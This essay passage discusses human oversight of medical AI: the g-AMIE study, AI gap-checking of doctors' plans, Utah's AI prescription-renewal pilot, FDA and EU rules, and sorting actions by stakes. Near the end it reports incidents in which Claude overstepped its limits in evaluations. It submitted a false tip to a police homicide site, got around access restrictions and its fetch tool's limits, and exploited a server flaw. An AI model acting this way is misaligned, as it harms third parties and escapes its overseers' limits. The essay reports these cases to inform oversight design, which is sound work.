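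Actors played 60 invented patients. Each case went through three interviews, one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care doctor, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians followed the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same documents. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed and edited the drafts without knowing whether a person or a program had conducted the interview, and other doctors judged the results. A program graded the diagnoses and next steps against an answer key.

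| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct main diagnosis | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Recommended next steps covered by the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
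| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

g-AMIE was 28 percentage points ahead of the early-career doctors on diagnosis but less than 6 ahead on the plan. This fits the view that models are relatively better at diagnosis than at management. All three groups missed most of the recommended next steps, though, so the low score for plans isn't peculiar to the model.

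The independent judges found that the reviewing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits to the human clinicians' diagnoses helped more often, in 12 cases when the clinicians were doctors and 10 when they weren't. Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up advice better. If every change to a diagnosis mattered equally, reviewing g-AMIE's diagnoses would have prevented a loss of about $0.07L$ per case and caused one of $0.22L$, so it would have failed the formula even if the review had cost nothing.

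This calculation shouldn't be taken too literally. A good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. Doctors also disagree about what a good note looks like, so some of the 13 may reflect differences of taste. The ratings probably missed some of the review's benefits too. The reviewing doctors were consistently able to correct details that g-AMIE got wrong, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and used its supposed absence to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. A review that makes the average diagnosis slightly worse can still be worthwhile if it removes a few errors like that one, because $L$ is much larger for some errors than for others.

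Oversight also still takes much of a doctor's time. Reviewing g-AMIE's finished drafts took about 60% as long as a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. In interviews, the reviewing doctors described the work as a significant effort, and g-AMIE's long notes probably added to it. A busy clinic would be tempted to cut this time, starting with the careful reading. Even in the study, where Vedadi and colleagues told the doctors to act as if they were responsible for the patient, the judges thought that 43.3% of g-AMIE's messages had not received appropriate edits.

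When g-AMIE fails to ask an important question, the omission is hard to catch at this stage, however much time the doctor has. g-AMIE did not cover about a third of the examiners' warning signs. No good clinician would ask about all of them, but when an important question goes unasked, the doctor cannot tell from the note what the patient would have answered. A doctor who notices the gap can only arrange another consultation. Several of the reviewing doctors wanted a more flexible way to contact the patient.

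Scripted actors are also easier to interview than real patients, who forget their pills and contradict themselves. Every case had a known answer, and the doctors did not choose among the tests that a particular hospital could offer. Clinic staff in Boston had an advantage over AMIE in making that choice. None of the clinicians had trained for this unusual way of working, so the table is a poor guide to their ability in ordinary practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

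### Letting the model look for gaps

The doctor and model can also swap roles, with the doctor writing the plan and the model pointing out what seems to be missing. This suits the errors people make, since doctors in the NOHARM trial left out many actions their patients needed. It also leaves the doctor in charge of the inquiry, as Miller and Masarie wanted when they rejected the "Greek oracle".

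Hospitals already use simple versions of this. The FDA lists several programs that can fall outside its regulation of medical devices, including one that warns a doctor who prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, to a patient with low potassium. Others flag duplicate tests or remind the doctor that a patient is due for breast cancer screening. Each applies a fixed rule to a few facts. A language model could read the whole plan and point out, for example, that it has no instructions for the nurse if the breathless woman gets worse.

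False alarms are the main drawback. If 20 plans in 100 lack something important, and the model spots 15 of these gaps but also objects needlessly to 30 of the other 80 plans, only one objection in three is correct. That may be tolerable if the doctor can dismiss each false alarm in ten seconds. But after dismissing 20 of them in a morning, the doctor may dismiss a correct warning as well. Accepting every warning would mean ordering a lot of unnecessary tests.

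The model also has to be independent of the doctor it is checking. Lopez and colleagues found that a model can drop a correct diagnosis after reading a doctor's misleading notes, and a checker that overlooks the same things as the doctor can't find the gaps. It would help to have the model write its own plan from the facts before comparing it with the doctor's. Even then, the model may depend on the doctor for those facts, and if nobody recorded an old ulcer, neither can allow for it.

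There is little direct evidence for this arrangement. In the NOHARM trial, the researchers themselves combined the doctors' plans with the model's suggestions, many of which the doctors had ignored. A hospital might therefore have to require doctors to accept each objection or give a reason for rejecting it, which raises $r$.

### A program that renews prescriptions alone

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic make a narrow medical decision without a doctor, renewing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved program in the country that lets an AI system legally take part in such decisions. The agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial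 Intelligence Policy (2026) runs for 12 months.

The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* lists the main limits on the program. It can approve refills of 30 to 90 days, and only for drugs the patient already takes. It can't renew controlled substances, such as opioids. If it detects a clinical concern, it should pass the request to a clinician, but a doctor doesn't have to approve each eligible refill.

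Under these limits, someone has already made most of the difficult decisions by diagnosing the patient, choosing the drug and setting the dose. The program mainly has to check whether anything has changed. Each refill also covers at most 90 days, so someone has another chance to catch a mistake within that time.

The danger is in cases that only look routine. A woman who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for years may have become pregnant since her last renewal, and some of these drugs can harm a fetus. The program can pass her request to a clinician only if it asks about pregnancy or finds it in her records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records. It weighs the benefits of access against how much prescribers usually know when they renew a drug. That comparison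 is fair, because a doctor with 40 renewals to finish at the end of the day may not open every record either.

Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). At that rate, the program and the physician would disagree on about 100 of every 10,000 renewals, but the figure doesn't show in which direction. The direction matters because refusing a refill that the physician would have granted usually causes a delay, while granting one that the physician would have refused may put the patient in hospital.

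To allow for this, the review formula needs a separate loss for each kind of mistake. Suppose a program wrongly renews 1% of prescriptions, and a reviewer stops half of those but also needlessly delays 3% of the sound renewals. If each mistake carries a loss of 100, the review adds a net loss of about 2.5 per request. If a wrong renewal carries a loss of 1,000 and a needless delay a loss of 20, the review prevents a loss of 5 per request and causes one of 0.6, so it is worth up to 4.4 per request. To justify removing the doctor, the state would therefore need to know how bad the program's errors are as well as how often they happen.

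On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. Officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't approve such a pilot unless the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs.

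The case for another of the state's renewal agreements, for mental health, is a shortage of staff. The Utah Department of Commerce reports that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare. Without unsupervised renewals, some of them may get no renewal at all, and stopping a drug can be more dangerous than continuing it for another month. $r$ should then include the delay while a patient waits for a reviewer.

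### Where the law separates options from directives

Most medical software gets nothing like Utah's special agreement and has to follow general rules. In the United States, software that supports medical decisions counts as a device unless it meets all four conditions that Congress set in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016:

- It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
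- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

These conditions don't distinguish a list from a single answer. The FDA introduced that distinction in its 2022 guidance, when it interpreted the third condition, and it also ruled out numerical estimates of a patient's risk. The law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that this interpretation was inconsistent with the statute, which requires only that the software support or provide recommendations. The firm has a point about the wording, since advice to give one particular drug is still a recommendation.

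In January 2026, the FDA said it does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency kept its interpretation of the statute, under which such a program is still a device. Covington also notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

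In the FDA's examples, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, or a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. A program that named only embolism for the breathless woman would not qualify, since pneumonia is almost as likely. But the probabilities may come from the program itself. An overconfident program would rate the alternatives as highly improbable more often than it should, so more of its single answers would seem to qualify.

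In other examples, the FDA's decision depends on urgency. It would be lenient with a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but not with one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It accepts a single recommended treatment pathway for chronic back pain, but not for back pain after an injury. According to the National Law Review, the FDA no longer considers urgency under the third condition. It still does under the fourth, partly because automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

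A program that makes recommendations to patients is a device, even if the same list would be exempt when shown only to doctors. The distinction makes sense because the British participants in Bean's experiment gained little from the models.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, whether they list possibilities or make decisions. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

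This duty does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new deadlines are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside other products. Stand-alone systems include those for hiring and credit assessment. The date for a medical program depends on how the law classifies the program.

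Article 14 gives the overseer the power to overrule the system. The doctors who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses had full power to do the same, but this power does not ensure that an overseer's changes do more good than harm.

### Dividing by stakes instead of by task

The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions suggests another way to decide what needs a human check, by asking how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. With the reviewer from the first example, a model that is wrong in 10% of cases, and a review that costs 1, checking is worthwhile when $L$ is above about 43. A needless chest X-ray takes the breathless woman a few minutes and exposes her to a tiny dose of radiation, so a hospital could reasonably let the model order it. A needless anticoagulant could cause a bleed into her brain, so a doctor should approve it. Both belong to the same plan, so a rule that treated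 the whole plan as one decision would either delay the X-ray or let the model order the drug without a doctor's approval.

Incidents outside medicine support this approach but also show how it can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. Claude submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies.

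Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, describes one case in more detail. Claude Haiku 4.5's job on July 18 was to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude used its form to send a tip saying that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from* (2026).

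The assignment combined listing ideas with deciding which to act on. If Claude had only listed its ideas, a reader could have quickly crossed out a bad one like "submit a tip about this murder." The idea became harmful because Claude could act on it before anyone had read it.

In another case that Anderson reports, Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Filling in a form and submitting it are both part of carrying out a decision, but only the submission is hard to undo. Stopping before submission was therefore a sensible limit, but the model was able to cross it. g-AMIE's designers anticipated this kind of failure and added a second program to screen its replies. Anthropic took the blunter step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal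 Tests*. This makes the tests less realistic, but it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, though it is assessing its own product. We can't estimate how often Claude makes such mistakes from a handful of incidents without also knowing how many tasks it completed without trouble. The incidents are therefore more useful for deciding where to put a barrier than for measuring how unreliable the model is.

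Sorting actions by their stakes works only for actions that appear in the plan, so it misses the danger of leaving one out. Suppose the model doesn't list embolism as a possibility and recommends a chest X-ray, rest, and an appointment in a week. Each of these is low-risk and easy to undo, so a system that sends only dangerous actions to a doctor would let the whole plan through without review. The woman would go home with an untreated clot, and nothing in the plan would have prompted anyone to check for one.
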